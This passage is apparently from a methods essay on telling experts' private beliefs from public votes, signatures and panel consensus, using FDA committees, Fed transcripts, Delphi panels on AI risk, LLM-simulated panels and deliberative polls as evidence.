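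Everyone in this example reports her real view, including the third expert, who thinks there is an 80% chance that the drug is safe. A tally can match everyone's private belief and still be a poor count of independent opinions, so an organiser who wants to use it as evidence needs to know what people thought before they saw each other's votes.

### What changed at the FDA

Newham and Midjord analysed 10,466 votes that committee members cast between 1996 and 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. Experts can also agree because the evidence is clear, so Newham and Midjord built a statistical model in which some members use only their own information and others also consider earlier votes. They estimate that about half of members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other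 way. Only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted differently without seeing the earlier votes. Temporary members were more easily influenced than regular ones.

A small share of herd votes can make unanimous results much more common, since one changed vote can turn 10 to 1 into 11 to 0. In a simulation that started from even odds, herding raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%.

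*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation. The paper covers 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016 and finds a similar fall in unanimity, from about 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjusting for differences between the meetings. It argues that members who must vote without seeing how others vote have a stronger reason to question each other beforehand. To test this, the researchers used software to measure how widely the words in each transcript ranged in meaning. Discussions became broader after 2007, and this accounted for about half of the adjusted fall in unanimity. Members also spoke for more equal amounts of time and directed more of their questions to each other.

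If this explanation is right, some of the agreement that Newham and Midjord attribute to herding may have come from narrower discussions. Either way, a unanimous vote under the old rules was weaker evidence than it appeared.

The new rules may also have led to better advice. Among drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, the share that later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons fell from 6 of 70 to 5 of 145, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Among those that went on sale without the FDA's strongest safety warning, the share that later received one fell from 14 of 43 to 6 of 68. Problems had less time to emerge with the more recent drugs, but the fall in new warnings remained after the researchers allowed for this.

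All the committees switched at once, so there is no control group. At about the same time, the FDA tightened its rules on members' financial ties to drug companies. It had also faced fierce criticism since Vioxx's withdrawal in 2004, which may have made experts more willing to vote no. The results in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* held up when the researchers controlled for members' financial interests and looked only at the three years on either side of the change, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

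Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, point out that the reform also separated the vote from the explanation. Under the old system, members explained their votes as they cast them, and one member's comment could change how the next understood the question. Some of the earlier agreement or disagreement may therefore have been about slightly different questions.

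*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that members of a panel on heart devices who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. If later members were mainly copying earlier ones, we would expect the reverse. However, the analysis included only split votes, so it left out the unanimous ones, where copying would be most complete.

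Discussion before a vote can still help. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, find that deliberation made the FDA committees' decisions significantly more accurate. At a meeting on AI risk, participants should be free to share evidence but should keep their verdicts private until everyone has recorded one.

Simultaneous voting stops members of FDA advisory committees from copying each other's votes, but they still have to state their votes for the record. Urfalino and Costa found no sign that anyone had seriously considered a secret ballot, even though critics feared that drug companies were influencing members. People on all sides seem to have assumed that experts who advise the government should answer for their votes in public. That view is reasonable, but nobody knows how the members would have voted in secret.

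### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee provides some evidence on how publicity affects experts. Staff had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, members learned that staff had kept transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and members came to expect that everything they said would become public after five years.

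The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) tested this by comparing the four years before the discovery with the four years after. Members' contributions became longer and contained more numbers. When they discussed policy, they asked fewer questions and interrupted each other less.

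A simple before-and-after comparison is a problem here because the economy was changing, academic economists were joining the committee, and the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have less established reputations, so they have more reason to worry about how they look. Changes in the economy or the editing should affect both groups similarly.

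After 1993, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics than their experienced colleagues when presenting their views of the economy. In the policy discussion, which follows the chairman's proposal, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less language associated with dissent. Publicity seems to have made them prepare better and disagree less. Hansen and colleagues think the better preparation mattered at least as much, because newer members also gained influence over what others talked about.

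The transcripts also show that someone who saw only the formal votes would have badly underestimated how much committee members disagreed. Hansen and colleagues use a record by the economist Ellen Meade, who read the policy discussions from 1989 to 1997 and noted who disagreed with Greenspan's proposal. She found substantially more disagreement there than in the votes, which were usually unanimous or close to it. Members who had argued for a different interest rate often voted for the chairman's anyway, perhaps because they thought a united committee mattered more than a quarter-point difference in the rate.

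### What a signature shows

Joint statements on AI risk are weaker evidence of private belief than a committee vote, because people can usually decline to sign without anyone noticing. In the best-known example, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

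The statement is good evidence that many prominent people were willing to be seen taking the risk of extinction seriously, which was far from obvious at the time. It is weak evidence of how likely they thought extinction was. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign as sincerely as someone who put it at 50%, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. It also can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because nobody asked the signatories the same question earlier.

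A signature is weaker evidence of a person's beliefs when people who don't hold those beliefs would also sign. Suppose 90% of experts who are seriously worried about extinction would sign a statement if asked, and so would 30% of those who aren't, because a friend asked them or they like the other names on the list. A signature then triples the odds that the signer is seriously worried. If only 5% of the unworried would sign, it multiplies the odds by 18. A signature that could get someone fired is therefore stronger evidence than one their employer would welcome.

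The length of the list is hard to interpret for two other reasons. Readers don't know how many people declined or ignored the request, and 300 signatures suggest wider agreement if the organisers asked 350 people than if they asked 5,000. Late signers can also see who signed early. If they reason that Hinton and Bengio must know something, they are in the same position as the third expert on the drug panel, and their own signatures add little independent evidence.

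The 2025 Singapore Consensus, the much longer predecessor of the 2026 document, sets out research priorities for building trustworthy AI systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. Like other agreements about what to do, it doesn't show how dangerous its contributors think AI is.

Readers of a joint statement can't tell why its authors left something out. If a draft warned of extinction and the final version didn't, most participants may have rejected the warning, or only one government's delegate may have. Participants who sent no comments on the draft may have agreed with all of it or may not have read it.

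Organisers could clear up much of this with little effort. They could publish the number of people they invited, the successive drafts, and the number of participants who commented on each draft. They could also ask every participant to rate each main sentence confidentially, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and publish the results next to the text. Readers could then easily see if, for example, only half the participants believed a sentence that everyone had accepted.

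### The private-ballot test

The most direct way to find out whether a public vote reflects private beliefs is to hold private ballots on the same question just before and just after the vote. Since the discussion is over by the first ballot, new arguments can't explain a difference between that ballot and the vote. Each participant puts the same code on both ballots and on a record of their public vote, so the organiser can match each person's three answers without knowing who gave them.

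Suppose 40 experts vote on whether governments should treat extinction from AI as a global priority. The numbers are invented.

| First ballot | Public vote | Second ballot | People | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 18 | Voted as they believed |
| No | No | No | 8 | Voted as they believed |
| No | Yes | No | 8 | Went along in public only |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4 | Changed their minds during the vote |
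| Yes | No | Yes | 2 | Hid their support, perhaps for an employer |

Support was 50% on the first ballot, 75% (30 to 10) in the public vote, and 60% on the second ballot. The 25-point rise from the first ballot to the public vote measures how much the public setting moved the result. Fifteen of those points disappeared after the vote, which suggests that they were mostly normative influence. The other ten points, or four people, remained. Those four may have learned something from seeing how their colleagues voted, or they may have adjusted their beliefs to fit the vote they had just cast publicly.

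The 25-point gap is a net figure. Fourteen of the 40 people (35%) cast a public vote that differed from their first ballot, so the organiser should report both numbers.

In the ballot test, everyone answers both publicly and privately, so each person can be compared with herself. This has advantages over the usual experiments, in which one group answers publicly and another privately. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* notes that differences between the people in the two groups can make the result less clear, and that participants may find it odd to answer in private while everyone else answers aloud.

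A serious weakness of the test is that the first ballot may reduce the conformity the organiser wants to measure. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people who wrote down their own answer first were much less likely to go along with a group afterwards. A small gap between the private and public votes would then show that people voted honestly after a private ballot, but it would be weak evidence about meetings that don't hold one. To check, the organiser can split participants at random into two rooms after the discussion and hold the first ballot in only one of them. If 75% vote yes publicly in the room with the ballot and 90% in the room without it, the ballot probably made people more independent, although with 20 people in each room the difference could easily be chance.

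Some people will also change their answers between ballot and vote because they are undecided or careless. The organiser can estimate how many by having a third room vote in secret. If 5% of people there switch between the first ballot and the secret vote, then about 5% of people in the public rooms probably switched for the same reasons.

For a question about probability, participants can write a number on each private ballot and hold up a card with a number for the public vote. Suppose the median is 10% on the first ballot, 20% on the cards and 12% on the second ballot. Most of the apparent rise in concern then didn't reflect a change in private beliefs. The organiser should have everyone raise their cards at the same time, because otherwise people can copy whoever goes first.

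## What does anonymity do, and what do Delphi panels show?

A private ballot at a meeting hides people's answers for a few minutes, after they have all heard one another speak. In a Delphi panel, participants learn what the others think but are never told who said what, so the panel shows how much people revise their answers when they have little reason to worry about how they look.

### How a Delphi panel works

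The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the air force. Sackman, who later assessed the method for RAND, dates its origins to the late 1940s. In the best-known early experiment, published in 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to think like Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. The experts answered a series of questionnaires without debating face to face, and their estimates moved closer together.

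*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists four components of the Delphi method: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and statistical aggregation. Controlled feedback is what the organisers show panelists between rounds, which could be every individual estimate, a summary or a set of arguments. Statistical aggregation is how they combine the answers at the end, usually by taking the mean or median.

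Some panels have a fixed number of rounds, while others continue until the answers settle. Holey, Feeley and colleagues point out in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* that the criteria for stopping are often subjective. Organisers can look for consensus, when panelists give similar answers, or stability, when answers have stopped changing. A panel split between 5% and 50% is stable if nobody changes their answer any more. If organisers stop as soon as agreement passes a threshold, they may stop when random variation makes the panel look unusually united, so it is safer to fix the number of rounds in advance.

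Delphi panelists always write down an answer before they see anyone else's, and this may explain some of the method's resistance to group pressure better than anonymity does. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, writing down an answer first reduced students' conformity to a wrong majority far more than anonymity did.

### Anonymous to whom?

Organisers can hide a panelist's identity from the other panelists, from themselves or from the public. If other panelists don't know who she is, she can contradict a famous colleague without embarrassment. If the organisers don't know, she has less reason to give the answer they seem to want. If the public doesn't know, she can give an answer her employer would dislike.

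Few panels provide all of this protection. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 experts on the future of AI governance in Europe. The experts didn't know who else was taking part, but the researchers could see who had responded because they needed to know who had answered twice. Quotations are labelled "Respondent 20" and so on, so readers can follow one person's views without learning their name.

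Saeri and colleagues showed their 272 experts each other's comments without names. The survey software must have linked each person's answers across rounds, since it pre-filled their earlier answers. The paper lists many of the panelists as co-authors but doesn't reveal who gave which answer. These co-authors publicly took a position by putting their names to the whole paper, but their individual ratings are closer to their private beliefs.

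If panelists are anonymous even to the organisers, the organisers cannot match a panelist's answers across rounds unless panelists use codes, as in the private-ballot test, or an outside body keeps the list of names. Anonymity among panelists is harder to guarantee in a field as small as AI safety, where people may recognise a colleague's favourite argument.

### Why panelists revise their answers

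A Delphi panel works as intended if the panelists who know least revise their answers most, moving towards those who know more. If stubborn panelists keep their answers while modest experts give way, the panel will converge on the answers of people who know less. Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, investigated whether majority opinion, expertise and confidence influence who revises.

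In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that some normative and informational pressure towards consensus remains even when panelists are anonymous. They warn that a panelist's confidence may signal status even when it is a poor guide to what she knows. This could easily happen on a panel about AI risk, because a comment beginning "It is obvious to anyone who has trained these models" can carry authority without a name attached.

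To test how much panelists follow the group, Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, gave them false information about the group's answers. Most of them tended to move towards it, although they had no good reason to. Further rounds strengthened the effect, and panelists mostly became more confident in their answers. Tolon concluded that a clear qualification in the subject isn't enough to make someone a good panelist. Growing agreement and confidence also aren't reliable signs that a panel is making progress, since false feedback produced both in this study.

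*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports a laboratory experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions several times and saw only an accurate summary of the group's answers between attempts. The summaries substantially influenced people's answers, even though the questions had correct answers and the researchers rewarded people for admitting ignorance.

In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) had more control over what people saw. They first collected answers and reasons from 30 people on ten yes-or-no questions about near-future events. Another 252 people then answered the same questions, each as if she belonged to a group of 7 to 19. The researchers took the other members' answers from the 30 earlier participants, selecting them so that twice as many people disagreed with her as agreed. She could then revise her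 answer.

People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were more likely to change their answers. How confident people were at the start made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that confident experts will keep their answers while unsure ones change theirs. People changed their answers less often in groups of 10 than in groups of 7, then more often again as groups grew to 19.

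The researchers also varied whether each side's answers came with one reason, repeated in slightly different forms, or with three different reasons. On its own, this made no clear difference to how often people changed their minds, but both sides gained reasons, so the effects may have cancelled out. Every participant faced a two-to-one majority against her, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the majority.

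The approach is still very useful for testing feedback, because each participant counts as a separate case. Bolger and colleagues calculate that comparing Delphi groups of five and nine would require 840 people in an ordinary experiment, but only 120 with prepared feedback, plus perhaps 60 to supply the answers.

### When convergence is only drift

Suppose five experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. After each round, the organisers show them only the group's median, and each expert moves their estimate 40% of the way towards it.

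| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 11% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 40% | 32% | 27% |
| E | 70% | 50% | 38% |
| Mean | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 65 points | 39 points | 23 points |

By the third round, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates has shrunk by nearly two thirds, even though nobody has heard an argument. The mean has also fallen from 29% to 23%, because the high estimates started further from the median and so moved further. Estimates of catastrophic risk are often lopsided like this, with most low and a few very high. An organiser who reported the mean could easily conclude, wrongly, that the discussion had reassured people.

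Moving towards the median can be sensible, but the closeness of the final answers then says little about whether anyone found the arguments convincing.

Asking panelists why they revised their estimates may not reveal a drift towards the panel's mean. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) examined human experts' written explanations from an earlier study of ransomware attacks that use AI. Between rounds, a measure of spread in the experts' estimates fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the experts moved towards the mean without mentioning it in writing. Other people's reasons may have persuaded some of them, but anyone reading only the explanations would have missed how much influence the mean might have had.

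Organisers can test for drift by randomly giving panelists different feedback. The next table shows invented results for panelists whose initial estimates were all below a median of 30% and averaged 10%.

| Feedback before the second answer | Average second answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Other panelists' reasons | 15% |
| The median | 19% |
| The median and the reasons | 21% |

Two points of the rise happened without any feedback, perhaps because of regression to the mean or more time to think. Seeing the reasons added three points to this, seeing the median added seven, and seeing both added nine, so most of the rise in this panel came from seeing the median.

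In a variation, everyone sees a real median. The organisers split the first-round answers into two random halves and calculate the median of each, say 20% and 30%. They show each panelist one of these medians, accurately described as the median of half the panel, and give everyone the same set of reasons. Suppose estimates then fall by an average of one point among panelists shown 20% and rise by an average of three among those shown 30%. A ten-point difference in the displayed median has produced a four-point difference in the average change. The reasons can't explain this because everyone saw the same ones.

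Researchers also need to check who drops out under each type of feedback, because if feedback annoys dissenters and they leave, agreement will rise even if nobody changes an answer. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, compared two types of feedback in a real panel of experts. They measured drop-out, changes of opinion and agreement, and describe the results as "mixed messages".

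### The panel of 272 AI experts

Saeri and colleagues ran the largest of these AI studies in three monthly rounds, from September to November 2025. Their experts came from 37 countries, although 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. The researchers tracked 826 invitations, which led to 163 completed surveys. Other experts nominated themselves or came through professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI.

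The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except when naming their top concerns. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They judged how vulnerable different groups and industries were to each risk, and who was responsible for dealing with it. They also divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as a global collapse of democracy.

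Assuming no new measures against AI risks, the panel gave an average probability of catastrophic harm of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The average was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. Both averages fell to about 12% when the panel assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public page, presents these averages as what "experts judged", but the experts' views varied widely. Saeri and colleagues say in their paper that the panel disagreed most about the extremes, with experts differing sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

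#### What counted as consensus

Experts rated vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5. The paper defines consensus on these ratings as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. The supplement puts the second threshold at 50%, so a question with 55% of answers on the median could reach consensus under the supplement's definition but not the paper's.

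Saeri and colleagues found that agreement was strongest at the extremes. When the median rating for a group's vulnerability was 5, the panel reached consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% when it was 3. The consensus rule itself may explain part of this. If the median is 5, at least half the answers must be 5, so the panel is already at or near the second threshold. If the median is 3, the answers can be more scattered. For example, if 28% of experts answer 2, 44% answer 3 and 28% answer 4, everyone is within one point of the median, but the panel still doesn't reach consensus. However, the 90% condition is harder to meet when the median is 5, because only ratings of 4 and 5 count as close to it. It is therefore hard to say how much of the pattern reflects real agreement.

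The study had no consensus threshold for the probabilities of harm. Saeri and colleagues argue that such thresholds don't suit questions where each expert spreads points over several outcomes. This is reasonable, but they could have reported how much the experts' probabilities of catastrophe varied in each round.

#### What the panelists saw

Between rounds, panelists could see histograms of the group's ratings and read each other's comments. For at least some questions, an AI-written summary appeared above the comments. In the third round, for example, the summary for the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals opened with experts who predicted substantial to severe harm and ended by contrasting them with those who found the risk implausible. Panelists could then open 12 comments under the heading "Reasoning", although 125 experts had claimed expertise in this risk. A few people therefore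 supplied most of the arguments, and the AI-written summary emphasised some of these over others. Giving half the panel a summary that began with the sceptics would have shown whether this emphasis affected the ratings.

The comments show that some panelists read the feedback and argued with it. One was surprised that more people didn't see the arts and recreation sector as highly exposed to toxic content, and mentioned sex chatbots. Another dismissed the claim that bias comes from developers' choices as "a mere hand-waving argument". A third drew on other people's comments to point out that the question didn't make clear whether to count all the harm AI causes or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. An expert who changed her rating after reading that comment may have been answering a different question than before.

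#### Did the experts change their minds?

Saeri and colleagues describe the final ratings but don't report how far answers moved between rounds. The experts may have agreed about who is most vulnerable before they saw any feedback. The researchers have made their data public, and if the files include every round, anyone could calculate the net change, gross change and convergence.

Even then, unchanged answers would be hard to interpret. To save time, the researchers filled in each person's earlier answers in later rounds, so an answer that an expert clicked past without thinking would look the same as one she had reconsidered and kept. Pre-filling does stop people from changing an answer by accident because they have forgotten it, so the changes that do occur are more likely to be deliberate. Organisers could leave the questions blank in later rounds for a random half of the panel and compare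 how often each half changes its answers. They could also ask everyone to tick "I have reconsidered this and want to keep it".

The panel had no control group, so the changes may have had other causes, such as AI news during the two months. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, a good rate for such a demanding survey, but the other 58 may have reacted differently to the feedback.

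Shared feedback also makes the study's margins of error harder to trust. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities. They calculated it by bootstrapping, repeatedly resampling the experts' answers to see how much the average varies. If feedback leads experts to give more similar answers, the interval shrinks, even if the panel knows no more than before. First-round answers would better reflect the experts' uncertainty.

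### Looking for disagreement

In a Policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff developed around 1970, organisers try to bring out the main disagreements about a policy rather than settle them. Ojanen and colleagues chose this format for their study of European AI governance in 2024. They invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Experts separately rated how likely and how desirable a development was, then explained their answers.

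About 86% of respondents thought it desirable for strong global institutions to govern AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. Someone at a meeting who says "we won't get a treaty" may oppose a treaty or just think one is unlikely, and asking only about support would not reveal the difference.

The written answers also showed that experts who gave similar ratings for the size of AI's risks had different risks in mind. Some were concerned about harm to society in the near or medium term, and others about threats to humanity's survival. Showing these experts the group's median rating might have brought their ratings closer together without resolving their disagreement about the risks.

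Ojanen and colleagues defined consensus much less strictly than Saeri and colleagues, calling it "high" if more than 80% of answers fell into two neighbouring categories. When they asked whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models, 41% of experts chose "unlikely" and 41% chose the neutral option. This counted as high consensus, but it would have failed under Saeri and colleagues' rule because only 41% of answers were on the median. The word "consensus" in a summary therefore means little unless the organisers explain how they defined it.

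The study can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because the second round had different questions and seven of its 19 respondents were new. Ojanen and colleagues also didn't show the panel the full results of the first round. They wanted a wide range of views, and newcomers would have struggled to refine answers they had never given. These were sensible choices for mapping a debate, but the panel probably missed some of the disagreement because it included only two people from industry in the first round and one in the second.

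Organisers could combine the two approaches by using a Policy Delphi to find out what participants disagree about, then asking them the same few precisely worded questions before and after the meeting.

### What anonymity costs

Anonymous experts don't have to defend their answers under their own names, which makes it easier to admit doubt, but also to be careless or promote an employer's interests. Saeri and colleagues argue that because they collected answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, panelists' interests had limited potential to influence the results. Combining many answers dilutes any one person's bias, but anonymity prevents readers from checking for it. Nine panelists worked at leading AI companies, and nobody outside the project can tell whether they rated those companies' responsibility lower than the other panelists did. Reporting average ratings by type of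 employer would help, as long as each group was large enough to hide individuals.

Anonymity also deprives panelists of information. At a meeting, a participant can give a biologist's view of bioweapons more weight than a lawyer's, but on an anonymous panel she may see only that someone considers the risk exaggerated. Letting people rate only the subjects they know reduces this problem, but experts in the 272-person study judged their own expertise in each risk. Organisers could add a short label to each comment, such as "has worked on biosecurity for over five years". Too much detail would identify the commenter, while too little might turn the label into a mark of status.

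People may also put less effort into a task when nobody will notice. Bolger and colleagues describe this as a common problem in groups and say it becomes more likely as groups grow larger and more spread out. A big online panel is both. Only 12 of the 22 experts in the first round of the Policy Delphi returned for the second, whereas 79% of the 272-person panel completed three rounds. Co-authorship and pre-filled answers may have helped keep people involved, but the studies differed in too many ways to be sure.

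Organisers can keep most of the benefits of anonymity without hiding everything. They could publish the list of panelists and their affiliations, keep individual ratings confidential, and invite panelists to sign their comments. But if only famous experts sign, their comments will stand out, so it may be better to reveal names only after everyone has submitted a final answer.

### Panels of language models

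Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models. They gave the models different roles, such as malware specialist or intelligence analyst, and had them estimate risks in several rounds, with another model summarising the answers between rounds. When the models predicted how well AI agents would do on tests of hacking skill, the estimates from the two strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the real results at between 0.91 and 0.98.

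The same experiments show why convergence in a simulated panel is weak evidence about human belief. On one set of questions, estimates from different roles played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 points after feedback. Estimates from different models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after it. The roles had apparently supplied much of the initial variety within a panel, and feedback removed most of it but left the larger disagreement between models. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by first-round answers and differences between models, rather than by the final spread within a panel.

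More capable models might estimate risks better, but they still couldn't reveal whether a particular sceptic was convinced by an argument or kept quiet to protect her job. *PSI-Delphi* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) proposes simulated panels for setting priorities when there is no data or correct answer to check against. In such cases, it is especially tempting to treat agreement among the simulated experts as confirmation, and there is little to show whether they are wrong.

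Simulated panels could be more useful for testing a questionnaire, so that an organiser can fix ambiguous wording before the first survey. In the ransomware study, one question gave both the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment ($550,000). It was meant to be about the size of a payment once a victim had decided to pay, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures. After Lorenz and Fritz stated the intended meaning explicitly, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

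## What do deliberative polls show about changing minds?

In a deliberative poll, people argue face to face or by video and only their survey answers are confidential, whereas a Delphi panel hides who said what. Deliberative polling is James Fishkin's method, and it has produced some of the largest before-and-after studies of organised discussion, including several about AI.

### The method, step by step

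Organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey it before anyone sees any material. Participants then receive a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee of people with different views has checked the briefing for accuracy and balance. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, usually over a weekend. A moderator tries to cover both sides and give everybody a chance to speak. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the experts answer in front of the whole sample. At the end, participants answer the original survey again in confidence.

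Participants in a deliberative poll don't vote by show of hands, and their groups don't have to agree on anything. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with citizens' juries and similar forums, which work towards a shared recommendation. Poll participants therefore have less reason to go along with the rest of their group. In the stronger studies, a control group answers both surveys without getting the briefing or joining the discussions.

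### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the US spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They stayed in the same groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people recruited from the same national survey panel answered the surveys at home.

Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues focus on 26 that sharply divided the parties. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other. The table shows some of the largest shifts and one case where a party's ratings hardly changed.

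| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
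| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | Democrats | 89% | 91% |

The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, they either converged significantly compared with the control group or ended up on the same side. The gap widened slightly on the Green New Deal, oil and gas production, and capital gains tax, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

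People who started at 0 or 10 moved a long way. Republicans who had given the trade agreement a 0, for example, gave it an average of 5.0 after the weekend. Regression to the mean would account for some of this, but the most extreme Democrats and Republicans still converged significantly on all 26 proposals when Fishkin and colleagues compared them with the control group.

Participants also came to like the other party more. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. In the control group, both ratings fell by less than a point.

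These shifts were much larger than most in the experiments on like-minded groups, and they went in the opposite direction. A weekend with balanced materials and political opponents can evidently change what people write on a confidential form, even on subjects where they started with strong views.

### What lasted a year

The researchers surveyed both groups again about a year later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report significant differences between participants and the control group in voting intentions and actual voting. They attribute these differences to greater political engagement, which they treat as a latent variable, a trait they infer from several answers because they can't measure it directly.

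The changes in policy views seem to have been less durable. The 2021 paper says in a footnote that some effects had faded by the later surveys, while others, such as the difference in voting intention, were dramatic. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page on the experiment, asks students why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". This question is weak evidence of how far opinions reverted, but it agrees with the footnote that at least some did.

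One possible reason is that participants went home to the same friends and news sources, which again gave them mostly one side's arguments. Experts who return to a laboratory or campaign group after a meeting on AI risk are in a similar position. A workshop may also make some experts more active, for example by leading them to publish more about AI risk over the following year, without changing their beliefs.

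Organisers can calculate how much of a belief change lasted by comparing participants with the control group just after the meeting and again later. If participants' estimates rise by six points more than the control group's during a meeting, and the difference is 1.5 points a year later, about a quarter of the effect has lasted.

### Deliberative polls on AI

Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has run a series of deliberative polls on AI, many of them with Meta, which calls them Community Forums. The largest took place online in October 2023 and was about how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US, and 1,108 people in control groups.

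For 36 proposals in each country, the researchers subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change. The table shows some of the results on a scale from 0 to 10, with asterisks marking statistically significant ones.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
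| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| Chatbots should get information mainly from the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible even if the user isn't informed | −0.52* | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Chatbots should cite local media and national guidance even against their maker's values | −0.14 | +0.16 | +0.14 | −0.03 |

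Participants' views changed most clearly on chatbots' use of users' conversations. They turned against secret use and became more favourable if users could see and delete the record. Most opinions hardly moved. Only 30 of the 144 comparisons (36 proposals in four countries) were statistically significant, and about seven would be expected to be significant by chance. Chang and colleagues also used ordinary t-tests, which ignore that people in the same discussion group can influence each other, so the evidence for some of the 30 changes may be weaker than it looks.

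The control groups changed the conclusions in several cases. For example, support for humanlike chatbots that don't inform the user fell by 0.69 points among German participants and by 0.50 points among Germans who only took the surveys. Little of the participants' shift can therefore be attributed to the forum.

A difference from the control group can also be misleading. The largest German effect, 1.01 points on national organisations, combines a rise of about 0.48 points among participants with a fall of 0.53 in the control group. Participants had started 0.70 points lower than the control group. If that gap was mostly chance, regression to the mean could have closed it, accounting for up to 0.70 points of the effect.

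Chang and colleagues also confuse net and gross change at one point. The share of Spanish participants who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 37.7% to 53.7%, and they write that 16% changed their minds. That is only the net change. The share who changed their minds could have been much larger, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

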